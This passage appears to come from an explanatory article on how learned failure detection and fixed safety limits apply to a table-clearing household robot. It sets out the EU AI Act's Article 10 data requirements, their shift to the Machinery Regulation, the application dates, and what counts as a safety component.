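An alarm can also come too late. In one of SAFE's real runs, it came after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The robot could still pick up a wooden block and try again, but the alarm would be too late to save a wine glass. The table-clearing robot can use learned detection to call for help with a wedged plate, but it should rely on the fixed limits to protect people's hands.

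### What EU law requires

In its original 2024 wording, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the datasets behind high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The datasets must also suit the setting in which people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps in them.

These duties no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and Article 10 isn't one of them. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the relevant ones in the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection.

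| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as certain biometric systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products that remain directly under the Act; deadline for the new machinery requirements |

The Machinery Regulation may therefore apply for about a year and a half without the additional AI requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the regulation's general health and safety requirements apply in full during that time. It adds that the real effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

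The law treats a learned safety function differently from a feature that only adds convenience. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A camera system that detects hands and stops the arm fits the first part of the definition. The policy that moves the dishes isn't meant to reduce risk, but it could fall under the second part if its mistakes can injure someone. The manufacturer would also have to check whether a household robot counts as machinery or comes under other product rules.

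Neither Article 10 nor the instructions to the Commission set a numerical threshold for coverage, such as a minimum number of kitchens or a percentage of conditions, though the new machinery requirements could still include one. The safety standard ISO 10218:2025 and guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, on complete and representative data are also relevant to robot makers. But the standard covers industrial robots and the guidance covers aviation, so a numerical threshold in either would not be a coverage requirement for a robot in a private home.

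Under Article 10, whether data is adequate depends on the robot's intended purpose, so operating conditions affect how much coverage is enough. If the stated purpose excludes tables of 80 cm or more, a lack of recordings at those heights is not a gap in the data for that purpose. The manufacturer must still expect some owners to put the robot at a high table, so a height check that prevents the arms from starting is safer than an instruction in the manual.
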